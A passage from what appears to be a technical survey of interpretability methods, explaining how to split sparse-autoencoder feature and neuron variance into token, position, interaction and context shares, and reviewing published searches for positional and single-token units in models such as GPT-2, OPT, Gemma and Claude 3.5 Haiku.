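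Plots of averages have the same problem. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* shows the average activation of GPT-2 SAE features at each position. With the first token included, the main thing to see is its high value. Without it, there is a wave with about two periods. The pattern disappeared when the positional embeddings were set to zero or shuffled, which suggests that it comes from them and not from the kinds of words that appear early. (Both changes also made the model worse at predicting text, so they aren't a perfectly clean test.)

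Position 0 may still have real position features, as it does at GPT-2's input. Its column can be computed exactly, so the simplest solution is to report it separately.

### Splitting a feature's variance

Once there is a sample, one can write each activation as a sum of five terms:

$$f = \mu + \alpha_t + \beta_i + \gamma_{t,i} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_t$ is the token's mean minus $\mu$, and $\beta_i$ is the position's mean minus $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{t,i}$ is whatever the cell's mean contains beyond those three terms, and $\varepsilon$ is the deviation of one activation from its cell's mean, which comes from the earlier tokens. Statisticians call this a two-way analysis of variance. If every token is equally common at every position, the variances add up:

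$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \mathrm{Var}(\alpha) + \mathrm{Var}(\beta) + \mathrm{Var}(\gamma) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

Dividing each term by the total gives the variance shares for token, position, interaction and context.

The smallest useful example has two tokens and two positions, all equally common, and a feature whose activation is 1 on " the" at the early position and 0 otherwise.

| | Early | Late | Mean |
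|---|---|---|---|
| " the" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| " dog" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The total variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The two token means each lie 0.25 from the overall mean, so token accounts for 0.25² = 0.0625 of the variance, and so does position. Together, the token and position effects predict 0.75 for an early " the", 0.25 for a late " the" and an early " dog", and −0.25 for a late " dog". Each prediction is off by 0.25, so the interaction also accounts for 0.0625. Token, position and interaction therefore each account for a third of the total variance.

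If the feature fires on an early " the" in only half of all contexts, the mean of that cell drops to 0.5. Token, position and their interaction then each account for one seventh of the variance, and context accounts for the remaining four sevenths.

These shares depend on the mix of inputs as well as on the rule for when the feature fires. Suppose " the" makes up 4% of tokens instead of half, and the feature still fires on every early " the". The token and interaction shares are now 49% each, and the position share falls to 2% because 96% of tokens never activate the feature at any position, so knowing the position alone hardly helps to predict whether it fires.

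A threshold can create an interaction from two parts that only add, so an interaction doesn't prove that a model has learned something specific about a combination. Houghton and colleagues saw this in small networks that they trained on artificial languages. When the language had no interaction between word and class, networks with a ReLU threshold still had a detectable one in 45% of runs, against the 5% expected by chance. The median interaction was tiny, about 0.6% of the word-and-class structure in the widest networks. Linear networks can't produce an interaction.

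### When the order of fitting matters

In natural text the cells are unbalanced, so the variances no longer add up to the total. For example, a feature might be 1 on every capitalised token and 0 on all others, regardless of position. If 80% of early tokens but only 20% of late ones are capitalised, with equal numbers of early and late tokens, the feature's mean is 0.8 early and 0.2 late. Position alone therefore accounts for 0.3² = 0.09 of the total variance of 0.25, or 36%.

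Fitting position first and then token attributes 36% to position and 64% to token, while fitting token first attributes 100% to token. Statistical software that adds factors one at a time will return either answer, depending on the order in which the user lists them.

Reporting what each factor adds when it comes last is more informative. In this example, token adds 64% and position adds 0%, and either could account for the other 36%. Another option is to calculate the mean of each cell and weight all cells equally, which makes the position share zero here. This requires data in every cell, which is another reason to use common tokens and broad position bands.

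Song and Zhong avoid the problem for whole vectors because their two factors are position and text. If every text has one vector at each position, the table has no gaps and the order doesn't matter. But they don't include token identity as a factor, so its effect is spread over the text means, the residual and, where certain words are more common at certain positions, the position means.

### Rare tokens appear to explain noise

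A token that occurs only once in a sample has a mean equal to its one activation. It "explains" that activation perfectly, even if the activation is random. Take a feature that is pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The mean of a token with $n_t$ occurrences has variance $\sigma^2/n_t$ and counts $n_t$ times in the total, so on average each token contributes $\sigma^2$, no matter how common it is. With $K$ distinct tokens among $n$ samples, the expected share for token identity is

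$$\frac{K-1}{n-1}$$

For 100,000 samples with 20,000 distinct tokens this is 20%. A feature whose true token share is 5% would show about 24%.

Position has far fewer values, so 128 positions appear to explain only 0.13% of the same noise. Comparing the two shares directly is therefore biased toward token identity. Noise inflates the interaction's share even more. If the 100,000 samples fall into 80,000 different token-position cells, the cell means appear to explain 80% of pure noise, and about 60 percentage points of that are counted as interaction.

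Using fewer groups reduces the bias. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) calculates how much a neuron's variance falls once one knows whether a yes-or-no description applies to the token. That is only two groups, so noise explains practically nothing, but one has to think of the right description first. (For position, the paper uses mutual information instead.)

The general remedy is to estimate the means on one half of the data and test them on the other, because noise in the first half can't predict noise in the second. Noise in the estimated means still makes the predictions worse, so this version of the test underestimates the effect of rare tokens. For a pure-noise feature, a token mean based on two samples gives 1.5 times the squared error of the overall mean, so the token appears to explain −50% of the variance.

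Multiplying the estimates from the two halves avoids both errors. With $A$ and $B$ for the halves, and $q_t$ for the weight of each token,

$$S_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_t q_t\,\hat\alpha_t^{A}\,\hat\alpha_t^{B}}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

Suppose a token has no effect, but chance makes its estimate +0.3 in one half and −0.2 in the other. Squaring each estimate gives 0.09 and 0.04, which both count as signal, but multiplying the two estimates together gives −0.06. Over many tokens, such products average out to zero. A real effect has the same sign in both halves, so its products are positive and don't average out.

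Houghton and colleagues applied this product to whole vectors and repeated the calculation with 200 random splits to get a range of uncertainty. They tested it on artificial vectors whose effects they had set. When the variation between contexts was 50 times the variation between words and classes, the estimate was 10.0% for a true interaction share of 10%, and 0.01% for a true share of zero.

Each text should go entirely into one half of the split. If a recipe contains " flour" twelve times and six of those land in each half, both halves share the recipe's context, and the effect of that context looks like an effect of the token. Even a correct split doesn't help much with a feature that fires on one token in 10,000, because it fires only about ten times in 100,000 samples, and shares based on ten events will vary a lot from one set of samples to the next.

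### What the shares look like in practice

A forum comment on early SAE work proposed calculating the share of each feature's variance that position explains. The commenter would accept that the SAE separates positional from semantic information if every feature's share was close to either 0% or 100%.

The proposal takes little compute, and position has few enough values that noise is a minor problem. But a position share near zero doesn't rule out an effect of position. In a sample that again has only two tokens and two positions, all equally common, a feature could fire at 1 on an early " the" and a late " dog" and at 0 otherwise. Its mean would be 0.5 at both positions and on both tokens, so the position and token shares would be zero and the interaction share would be 100%. Ruling out an effect of position would therefore also require estimating the interaction on held-out data.

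Intermediate shares are also hard to interpret. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a feature at layer 8 of GPT-2 small that fires on 6–38% of tokens in the first 40 positions and almost never later. If it fired at a constant strength on 20% of tokens at each of those positions and never later, in texts of 128 tokens, its position share would be only 15%. The other 85% would depend on which early tokens activate it. Under the proposal, this feature would count as a failure to separate position from meaning, which may be right, but someone who saw only the 15% might conclude that position matters little to it.

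There doesn't seem to be a published table of token, position and interaction shares for the features of a deeper-layer SAE. The nearest recent measurements are from Houghton and colleagues, who studied whole vectors rather than individual features. They split the variation in token vectors at the deepest layer of six models into word, grammatical class and their interaction. The word accounts for 19–38% of the variation, class for 1–3% and the interaction for 2–8%. The remaining 56–72% comes from the particular context.

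Such percentages depend heavily on the total used. For nouns and verbs in Pythia-1.4B, the interaction is 24% of the variation that word and class explain together, but only 7% of all the variation. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), which splits vectors by task and token at a fixed position, reports the interaction as a fraction of explained variance, so its figures are comparable with the 24%, not the 7%.

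When the analysis uses whole vectors, a few dimensions with very large values can also determine the result, so Houghton and colleagues divide each dimension by its standard deviation. In Pythia-1.4B, this lowers the class effect from 12% to 9% of the word-and-class structure and leaves the interaction at about 24%.

Another way to define the token's part is to use its embedding instead of an average. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) does this and finds that the embedding has a length of about 3.1, while the rest of the vector grows from 6.3 at layer 1 to 9.7 at layer 23. The two parts point in partly opposite directions (cosine about −0.35), so their squared lengths add up to more than the squared length of the whole vector and can't be used as variance shares. This definition also counts more of the vector as context. If the layers always add the same vector in response to " the",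 averaging includes that vector in the token effect, while the embedding definition treats it as context.

Houghton and colleagues don't include position as a factor, so its effect must be part of the shares they report. Most of it is probably in the 56–72% for context. Some may be in the class effect, particularly in their second comparison of subject nouns with object nouns, because English subjects usually come earlier in the sentence than objects.

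## Finding features that follow position

Searching a dictionary of tens of thousands of features requires a score that a program can compute for each feature and sort by. The position share from a variance split would work, but the main published searches used other statistics. Researchers ranked neurons by the mutual information between position and whether the neuron is active, and SAE features by the rank correlation between the feature's value and the distance from a boundary, such as the start of the text or the last full stop. Each statistic gives low scores to some units that follow position perfectly.

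### Mutual information

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched the feed-forward neurons of OPT, a family of open models from Meta with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. Like GPT-2, OPT adds a positional embedding at the input. Its neurons use ReLU, so each one is either exactly zero or active. For each neuron they took the fraction $r_i$ of texts in which it was active at position $i$, and computed

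$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[\, r_i \log\frac{r_i}{r} + (1-r_i)\log\frac{1-r_i}{1-r}\,\right]$$

where $T = 2048$ is the number of positions and $r$ is the average of all the $r_i$. This is the mutual information between activity and position. It measures how much less uncertain one is about whether the neuron is active once one knows the position, which is easier to see in an equivalent form:

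$$I = H(r) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_i H(r_i), \qquad H(r) = -r\log r-(1-r)\log(1-r)$$

They counted a neuron as positional if $I$ was above 0.05. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm. The examples here use the natural logarithm, so $I$ is in nats and can be at most 0.69, for a neuron that is always active at half the positions and never at the rest.

Suppose a neuron is always active at a quarter of the positions and never at the others. Then $r = 0.25$ and $H(r) = 0.56$. Every $r_i$ is 0 or 1, so each $H(r_i)$ is 0 and $I$ is 0.56, far above the cut-off. Suppose another neuron is active in 30% of texts at each position in the first half and in 20% at each position in the second half. Its $r$ is also 0.25, but $I$ is only 0.562 − 0.556, or about 0.007. In a large sample, a plot would clearly show the difference between 30% and 20%, but knowing the position hardly helps predict whether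 this neuron fires.

The cut-off also excludes neurons that follow position perfectly but fire at few positions. A neuron that always fires at $k$ positions and never elsewhere scores $H(k/2048)$, which is below 0.05 if $k$ is less than 18 (or less than 12 if the paper used base 2). Voita and colleagues began this search because they had noticed neurons that fire only at a few positions at the start of a text. But a neuron that fires at exactly the first 17 positions scores 0.048, so it doesn't count as positional. The same cut-off would miss single-position features like those at GPT-2's input, which score only 0.046 even in a window of 128 tokens.

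Dividing $I$ by $H(r)$ gives every perfect indicator a score of 1, whether it covers one position or a thousand. The neuron with firing rates of 30% and 20% would then score 0.012. But the ratio is unreliable for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires five times in a million tokens, at five random positions, the ratio is about 0.46. Requiring a minimum number of activations, or testing the pattern on new text, helps avoid this error.

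The undivided score is less affected by noise. For a neuron that fires reasonably often and ignores position, the expected score from $n$ tokens is about $(T-1)/2n$. With a million tokens that is 0.001, far below the cut-off, but with 100,000 tokens it is 0.01, which is higher than the 30-and-20% neuron's true score.

Voita and colleagues used only texts that filled all 2,048 positions, including Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and code. If a neuron shows the same positional pattern in all these texts, particular words are unlikely to be the cause, but the amount of preceding context still could be.

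Mutual information in this form also ignores how strongly a neuron fires. A neuron that is active everywhere, but ten times more strongly at the end of a text than at the beginning, scores zero. In models with a smooth activation function, such as the GELU used in GPT-2, no exact zero separates active from inactive neurons, so the score also depends on the activation threshold the researcher chooses.

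### Positional neurons in OPT and GPT-2

Some neurons in OPT oscillate, meaning they are active in several separate ranges of positions and inactive between them. In the clearest cases, the neuron is active if and only if the position is in one of its ranges. Others act as thresholds and are usually active only before or only after some position. Neurons in a third group are either always active or never active in some range, but don't have ranges of both kinds. For example, one might never fire beyond position 1,000 and fire in only some texts before that. The rest depend on position but have no range in which they are always or never active.

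In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten strongly oscillating neurons together cover all 2,048 positions. Their active ranges have similar shapes but are shifted relative to one another, so none of the ten is redundant. Oscillating neurons alone can leave some positions ambiguous, but threshold neurons help distinguish them. For example, an oscillating neuron that fires at positions 0–255, 512–767 and so on would be active at both position 100 and position 612, while a threshold neuron that fires only up to position 400 would be active only at position 100.

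Oscillating neurons were the most common positional type in models below 6.7 billion parameters, but the larger models had none. Their positional neurons were threshold neurons and, increasingly from 13 to 66 billion parameters, neurons that reach only one extreme. Voita and colleagues suggest that stronger models rely less on absolute position even though all of the models have positional embeddings. That may be right, but their method examines one neuron at a time. A larger model could encode position just as precisely by spreading the information over many neurons, each with an effect too weak to pass the cut-off.

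Positional neurons became more and then less prominent over roughly the first third of each model's layers, then did so again over the remaining layers, with weaker patterns the second time. The paper suggests that the early layers use position to detect local word patterns and the later ones use it to work with longer contexts.

To see whether such neurons need positional encoding, they trained two 125-million-parameter models on the same web text, one with positional encoding and one without. The model without it also developed many strong positional neurons, including thresholds, but no oscillating ones. In the model with positional encoding, oscillating neurons were present after 300,000 training batches but not after 50,000 or 150,000. The model without it was also trained for 300,000 batches and might have developed oscillating neurons with more training. But a causal mask distinguishes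 early positions much better than late ones, so a model that depends on the mask would plausibly learn a few broad thresholds more easily than a fine repeating pattern.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* repeated the search in GPT-2-style models trained from different random starting weights. It again found a variety of positional patterns, concentrated in layers 0 to 2. The examples come from neurons with close counterparts in the other models, which make up only 1–5% of all neurons. The paper notes that these positional neurons are puzzling, because the positional embedding could already include any output that depends only on position. The model may add this output later so that the first attention layer doesn't receive it, but the paper doesn't test this.

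### Rank correlation with distance from a boundary

Sun and colleagues searched for features that follow position in Gemma 2 2B, a rotary model. They measured distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the beginning of the input, as stand-ins for the start of the sentence, paragraph and text. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ between each feature's value and each distance, which is the ordinary correlation between their ranks. $\rho$ is 1 if the feature's value always rises with distance, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no overall trend.

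They ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each through the model. For each feature, they correlated distance with the projection of the residual stream onto the feature's decoder vector, not with the feature's activation, because the direction may carry position even where the value is too low for the feature to fire. They considered only dense features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, and counted a feature as positional if $\rho$ was above 0.4 or below −0.4. With about five million tokens, even a correlation of 0.01 would be statistically significant, so the cut-off selects for large effects. They chose it because the features above it formed visibly separate groups.

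Decoder vectors are not orthogonal, so a feature's projection also includes part of whatever lies in neighbouring directions. If a decoder vector overlaps with a strong position direction, the projection can correlate with position even if the feature's activation does not. It would be worth computing the correlation with position for both the projection and the activation.

Some features track distance from the start of the sentence, some from the start of the paragraph, and some from the start of the text. The sentence and paragraph features are prominent before layer 10, while the text features occur throughout the model. At layer 5, for example, feature 4341 is highest at the start of sentences, feature 8680 is highest at the start of paragraphs, and feature 697 follows distance from the start of the text. Dense features also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder vectors.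 If one feature in a pair has a correlation of 0.6 with position, the other will have one of about −0.6, so a count of position features may count many directions twice.

The paragraph feature seems to follow real paragraphs rather than newlines, since its pattern did not change when the researchers broke up the lines of a text with extra newlines. Distance from the last newline therefore only approximates what the feature tracks, and the true correlation may be higher than the measured one.

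Features for sentences and paragraphs were hard to tell apart. A new paragraph usually follows a full stop, so tokens close to a newline tend to be close to a full stop too, and features that correlated strongly with one distance also correlated strongly with the other. One could try to separate them by comparing tokens in the first sentence of a paragraph with tokens in later sentences that are the same distance from the previous full stop, say five tokens. But some features may not separate cleanly. The researchers point out that SAE training does little to keep dense features separate, so an SAE may learn mixtures of a sentence direction and a paragraph direction.

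A feature for capitalised words could also come close to the cut-off, or even pass it, because the first word of a sentence has a capital letter. A feature that fired only on that word would have a correlation of −0.38 with distance from the last full stop if every sentence had 20 tokens, and −0.43 if every sentence had 15. Repeating the calculation on lower-case words alone would rule out this confusion with token identity.

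### Patterns that each statistic misses

The table gives both statistics for some simple patterns over 2,048 positions. The rank correlation is between activation and distance from the start of the text.

| Pattern | Mutual information (cut-off 0.05) | Rank correlation (cut-off ±0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Always active in the first quarter, never later | 0.56 | −0.75 |
| Always active in the middle half, never elsewhere | 0.69 | 0 |
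| Always active, slightly weaker at each position | 0 | −1 |
| Always active at the first 17 positions, never later | 0.048 | −0.16 |
| Active in 30% of texts in the first half, 20% in the second | 0.007 | −0.10 |

Rank correlation misses the feature that marks the middle half of the positions because its value rises and then falls by the same amount. Mutual information misses the feature that weakens gradually because that feature is always active. Both measures miss the feature that marks the first 17 positions.

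An oscillating feature, which rises and falls more than once, has the same problem as the feature for the middle half. If a sine wave completes $k$ full cycles across the text, its rank correlation with position is at most about $0.75/k$ in magnitude, and the correlation is zero if the wave is symmetric about the middle. A wave with two full cycles reaches at most about 0.375, so it can't pass a cut-off of 0.4 even if position determines its value exactly. The search in Gemma therefore doesn't show whether the model has oscillating features like the neurons in the smaller OPT models. It also covered only dense features, so it excluded any that fire in only a narrow range of positions.

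A simple alternative is the variance of the feature's position means, which is the position term from the variance split. It detects bumps and waves as well as steady trends, and takes activation strength into account. Like the layer-0 position score, it tends to be higher for features with large activations. Comparing only features of similar strength, or dividing by the total variance, corrects for this.

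### The same feature from a different starting point

A sentence feature can look like noise when plotted against absolute position. Suppose it fires on the first five tokens of every sentence, and sentences vary in length but average 20 tokens. If each sample starts at a random point in a longer text, the feature fires in about a quarter of the samples at any given position in the sample, so its mutual information with absolute position is zero. Its mutual information with distance from the start of the sentence is 0.56 nats, because that distance determines exactly when the feature fires.

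If the samples instead begin at the start of a document, their first sentences are all aligned. The feature then fires in every text at positions 0 to 4, less regularly where the second sentence tends to begin, and at a nearly constant rate later on. Someone who looks mainly at the peak could mistake the feature for an early-position feature. The random offsets recommended earlier for separating token from position prevent this mistake, but they also remove the only sign in the plot that the feature depends on position.

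Splitting this feature's variance by token and absolute position would attribute most of it to context. A feature with a large context share may therefore still follow a simple rule about position. Finding such rules requires repeating the search with position measured from other starting points, such as the last comma or an opening bracket, and perhaps in units other than tokens.

### Distance from the start of the text in rotary models

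Ruscio and colleagues looked for absolute position in attention heads instead of features, using three rotary models other than Gemma: Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They predicted each head's attention from the distance between two tokens, with a separate free value for every distance, and then measured how much the fit improved when they added the tokens' absolute positions. R² rose by at most 0.05 for any head in Llama, 0.11 in Qwen and 0.24 in Mistral. In Llama the increase was about the same on random tokens as on Wikipedia text, so it doesn't come from the way people tend to begin a text.

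Nearly all of the effect came from the first 25 tokens. It was strongest for tokens 0 to 4, about a quarter as strong for tokens 5 to 11, and about an eighth as strong from there to token 25. The features in Gemma that track distance from the start of the text must cover a longer range. A feature active only for the first 25 of 1,024 tokens has a rank correlation of just −0.27, and it would have to stay active for about 58 tokens to reach −0.4. Both findings can be right, because the models differ and the stream may contain information about position that attention makes little use of.

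Attention can also depend on absolute position without any position feature. A head makes its attention weights add up to 1 by dividing by a sum over all the tokens it can attend to. Under a causal mask, that sum has $i+1$ terms at position $i$, so the weights would vary with position even if the scores behind them depended only on relative distance. Ruscio and colleagues removed the mask and estimated that, at the first five positions, the mask accounts for 49% of the effect in Mistral, 62% in Llama and 80% in Qwen. The estimate assumes that the contributions of the mask and the stream add up, which they describe as approximate. It implies that removing every position feature from the stream would leave much of the early effect in place.

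### Position as a curve through many features

In some texts, such as old e-mails, court rulings and source code, every line breaks before a fixed width. To predict the next line break, a model must track how many characters the line already contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They took ordinary prose, removed its newlines, and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

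They then averaged each feature's activation at every character count and kept those whose average varied smoothly and by a large amount. The features came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten of its ten million features met the criteria. Each fires over a range of counts, and the ranges overlap and widen further along the line. For example, on one word near character 42, a feature for roughly 35–55 characters and another for 45–65 were both active.

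Usually two of these features are active at a time, and their relative strengths give a more precise count than either feature's range. In a made-up example, one feature peaks at 45 characters and the next at 55. If their activations are 0.8 and 0.2, the count is around 47, even though no single feature represents 47. If they are 0.5 and 0.5, the count is around 50.

The residual stream vectors show the same thing. The researchers averaged the vectors at layer 2 separately for each count from 1 to 150, and found that 95% of the variation among the averages lies in six dimensions, where the averages form a twisted curve with neighbouring counts next to each other. A reconstruction from the ten features follows this curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' own vectors, much as a few straight segments approximate an arc.

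A linear probe makes the curve easy to miss. After layer 1, such a probe predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. A high R² only means that some direction through the curve rises with the count, so it doesn't show that the model represents the count along a single direction.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a single direction would work poorly. The first is that keeping neighbouring counts distinct would require a very large value for 150, and a transformer rescales its vectors before each layer reads them. Suppose a count of $n$ adds $n$ along one direction, and the rest of the vector has length 10 at right angles to it. After rescaling, only the vector's angle matters. Going from 10 to 11 characters turns the vector by 2.7 degrees, but going from 140 to 141 turns it by only 0.03 degrees. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart while the vectors stay at a similar length.

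The other reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. If both quantities lie along a line, an attention head's dot product of them is their product, which grows as either one grows and so doesn't peak where they are equal. If they lie on a circle at angles $a$ and $b$, the dot product is $\cos(a-b)$, which is largest when they match. Attention heads found in Haiku work roughly this way. They rotate one curve relative to the other so that a count matches a slightly larger width, and therefore attend most strongly to the previous newline when the end of the line is near. Several heads with different offsets together give a finer estimate of the remaining space than one head could.

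In another experiment, the researchers edited the count directly. At the end of a prompt where the line was 42 characters long, they subtracted the average vector for 42 and added the average for a different count. This changed whether the model predicted a newline, even when they edited only the six dimensions. Removing those dimensions had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline.

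A single feature is the wrong unit for a quantity like this. Listing features as "35–55 characters" and "45–65 characters" is accurate but omits their arrangement, which the comparison with line width depends on. Chughtai and Lau raised the same objection to the position features at GPT-2's input.

They also expected the number of position features to change with dictionary size. In Haiku, dictionaries of different sizes had features with very similar ranges, which is some evidence against this, although it concerns a different model and a different kind of position. Some features did split by line width. Of three features for about 20–45 characters, one fired at all widths, one mainly in wide lines, and one mainly near the end of the line. A search by character count alone would list all three as position features without showing that two of them also depend on something else.

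Removing features one at a time can also underestimate how much they matter. In image models with added position embeddings, Mannes and colleagues removed increasing numbers of the roughly 20 features that cover rows and columns. Most of the loss of spatial structure occurred when they removed the last few. In one model, a probe's accuracy at finding a patch's exact position fell from 99.7% to 22.9% when they removed the whole set, but only to 99.1% when they removed a random set of the same size. The 22.9% accuracy is still far above the 0.5% expected by chance, so even the whole set doesn't contain all of the position information.

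They found no such features in image models with rotary encoding. This is weak evidence that none exist, because they also found that the SAE's reconstruction alone changed the spatial structure considerably, and so judged SAEs unreliable there. There is more evidence for such features in rotary language models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the line-break study on open models. It ranked SAE features by the variance of their average activation across character counts, because many of the features are active only within a narrow range. One of the top features peaks near 62 characters in Llama 3.1 8B, and one peaks near 69 in Gemma 2 9B. In each model, the peaks of the top 20 features are spread over nearly the whole line. Automatically generated descriptions often missed what these features do, even when they sounded plausible.

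However, T-Tech wrapped every text at 150 characters, so the number of characters since the last newline almost determines the number remaining. A feature that peaks at 62 characters could equally be a feature for about 88 characters left. Gurnee and colleagues could separate the two because they varied the width. The count was easiest to read at layer 5 in Llama and layer 11 in Gemma 2 9B, both later than in Haiku. The single width may help explain this, since a probe could also have used features for the remaining space.

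The open models also have curves. In Llama, the first three principal components account for 97% of the variation among the average vectors, and the curve goes around about once every 155 characters. This period is close to the chosen line width and probably reflects the range of the data as much as the model, since the principal components of almost any smoothly changing sequence look like waves that fit its length.

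GPT-2 did much worse on this task, although it has a learned embedding for every absolute position. A probe for the character count reached an R² of 0.36 in GPT-2, compared with 0.79 in Llama and 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B. The GPT-2 models predicted 12–20% of the line breaks correctly, while Pythia-410m, a rotary model much smaller than the largest GPT-2, predicted 64%. T-Tech attributes the gap mainly to how much wrapped text the training data contained.

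## Finding features that follow token identity

A single plot of activation against position shows most of what a researcher needs to know about a position feature. A token feature is harder to find, because the researcher must first pick the right token out of tens of thousands and then decide how closely the feature follows it. Under the strictest published criterion, a unit must fire on nearly every occurrence of a token and on almost nothing else. Looser criteria are based on how much of the unit's variance the token explains, on only the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, or on a comparison of the unit's weights with the token's embedding, without using activations.

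### Token detectors in OPT

Voita and colleagues also looked in the first half of each OPT model for *token detectors*, neurons that fire if and only if the current token is one of a small set, regardless of the preceding tokens. They first selected neurons for which one to five tokens account for 95% of the activations. For each neuron, they then kept only the tokens on which it fires at least 95% of the time. The neuron counted as a token detector if the remaining tokens still accounted for at least 95% of its activations. They excluded BOS because it accounts for most of the activations of many neurons.

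A neuron can satisfy one half of this rule perfectly and fail the other. Suppose " weather" occurs 200 times in a million tokens:

| Neuron | Fires on " weather" | Fires on other tokens | Share of " weather" tokens on which it fires | Share of its activations that are on " weather" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 times | 19,800 times | 100% | 1% |
| B | 20 times | never | 10% | 100% |
| C | 196 times | 4 times | 98% | 98% |

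Only neuron C is a token detector. Neuron A fires on every occurrence of " weather", but it might respond to nouns in general. Neuron B fires only on " weather", but it does so for just 10% of the occurrences, so it must also depend on something besides the token, perhaps whether the text is a forecast.

A neuron can pass this rule and still depend partly on position or context. If " weather" is equally common at all 2,048 positions, a neuron that fires on it everywhere except the first 100 positions still fires on 95% of its occurrences. The rule also ignores activation strength, so a neuron that fires weakly on " weather" in most texts and strongly in a few can pass. A neuron can also pass by accident on a very rare token. If it fires once in the whole sample, on a token that occurs once, it scores 100% in both directions.

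The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors. Most of them respond to variants of one word, such as " title", " titles" and "Title", though one responds to forms of "he", "him" and "himself". No layer covers more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000, because each mostly covers tokens that the layers below it don't. Voita and colleagues also applied the 95% rule to sequences of three tokens and found neurons that detect specific sequences. These neurons depend on context, even though a simple list describes them completely.

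Over 80% of the token detectors suppress the tokens they detect. When a neuron fires, it adds its output vector to the residual stream, and one can work out from that vector which next tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. For example, the detector for " weather" promotes " patterns" and " conditions" but suppresses " weather".

Voita and colleagues conclude that the model deliberately removes information about the current token. The same weights would also fit a neuron that only lowers the chance of the same word appearing twice in a row, which is rare in English. Distinguishing these explanations would take an intervention, and Voita and colleagues analyzed only activations and weights. Either way, a search for neurons whose output resembles a token's own vector would miss most of these detectors.

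### How much variance a token explains

The 95% rule needs a clear line between firing and not firing, which GPT-2's smooth activation function doesn't provide. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* therefore uses the reduction in variance. Let $v$ be the neuron's activation and $y$ a label that is 1 if a description applies (for example, "the current token is ' weather'") and 0 if not. With $\beta$ for the fraction of tokens labelled 1,

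$$R = 1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

$R$ is 0 if the label is irrelevant and 1 if the label determines the activation exactly, since both variances in the numerator are then zero.

For a rare token and a neuron that is simply on or off, $R$ is nearly the product of the two percentages in the table. It is 1% for neuron A, 10% for B, and 96% for C. For a neuron that just reaches 95% on both percentages, $R$ is about 90%.

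$R$ also depends on how strongly a neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires on every " weather" and nothing else, at strength 1 half of the time and 3 the other half. It passes the 95% rule. Its mean on " weather" is 2, so its variance there is 1 and its mean square is 5. $R$ is therefore about 1 − 1/5, or 80%. The other 20% comes from position or context.

The weakness of $R$ is that it depends on having the right label. A neuron that fires equally on four equally common tokens has an $R$ of only 25% for each of them. *Universal Neurons* applied several hundred automatic labels to the neurons with close counterparts in the other models, using 100 million tokens. The labels covered individual words as well as properties such as "contains a digit".

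Unigram neurons, which respond to a single word or part of a word, were the most common kind. They occur mainly in the first two layers, often with several near-duplicates for the same word. The duplicates can differ in whether they respond to it as a whole word, at the start of a longer word or in the middle of one, so a label that covers all these cases may be too broad. Eighteen of the 26 letters also have neurons that fire most strongly on the letter by itself and less strongly on tokens that begin with it. These letter neurons are token-dependent, but a label for any one token would explain only part of what they do.

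One neuron seemed to fire whenever the *previous* token contained a comma. The researchers then reran their word tests with every label moved one token later and found many more context-dependent neurons of this kind, mostly in layers 4 to 6 of a 24-layer model.

In ordinary text, it can still look like a token neuron. Suppose " New" occurs 1,000 times and " York" comes next 600 times, while " York" occurs only 20 times without " New" before it. A neuron that fires on whatever follows " New" would fire on 97% of " York" tokens, and 60% of its activations would be on " York". The label "current token is ' York'" would get an $R$ of 0.58, which looks like a decent match if one doesn't also test the shifted label "previous token is ' New'", which would get an $R$ of 1.

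The 95% rule might not catch this either, because it allows up to five tokens. If " York", " Zealand", " Jersey", " Orleans" and " Hampshire" made up 95% of what follows " New" and rarely occurred without it, the neuron would count as a detector for all five. A more direct test is to put " York" after another word and see whether the neuron still fires.

This confusion is probably more common in later layers. *Tokenized SAEs*, which proposes giving an SAE a lookup table with one vector per token, reports that features respond most often to single tokens in early layers and to pairs of tokens in later layers.

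### Single-token features in sparse autoencoders

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues searched 3.9 million SAE features from six models: GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The SAEs come from different families, or collections that share a training recipe, with Bloom's SAEs covering GPT-2, GemmaScope covering the Gemma models, and LlamaScope covering Llama and DeepSeek-R1. GemmaScope uses JumpReLU, which sets activations below a feature's learned threshold to zero. LlamaScope's creators trained it with TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each vector, and then converted it to JumpReLU.

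Cho and colleagues were interested in features that fire on one word and its variants. They took each feature's 20 top-activating tokens from Neuronpedia and required three things:

- a gap ratio $(v_1 - v_2)/v_1$ of at least 0.3, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest activations in the list;
- a purity of at least 0.6, meaning that one word, in any of its variants, fills at least 60% of the list;
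- a complete word, which in practice means a token with a space in front.

In GPT-2 small, 364 features met all three requirements, and 331 of these (91%) were at layer 0. Layer 1 had 17, and the other ten layers had 16 between them.

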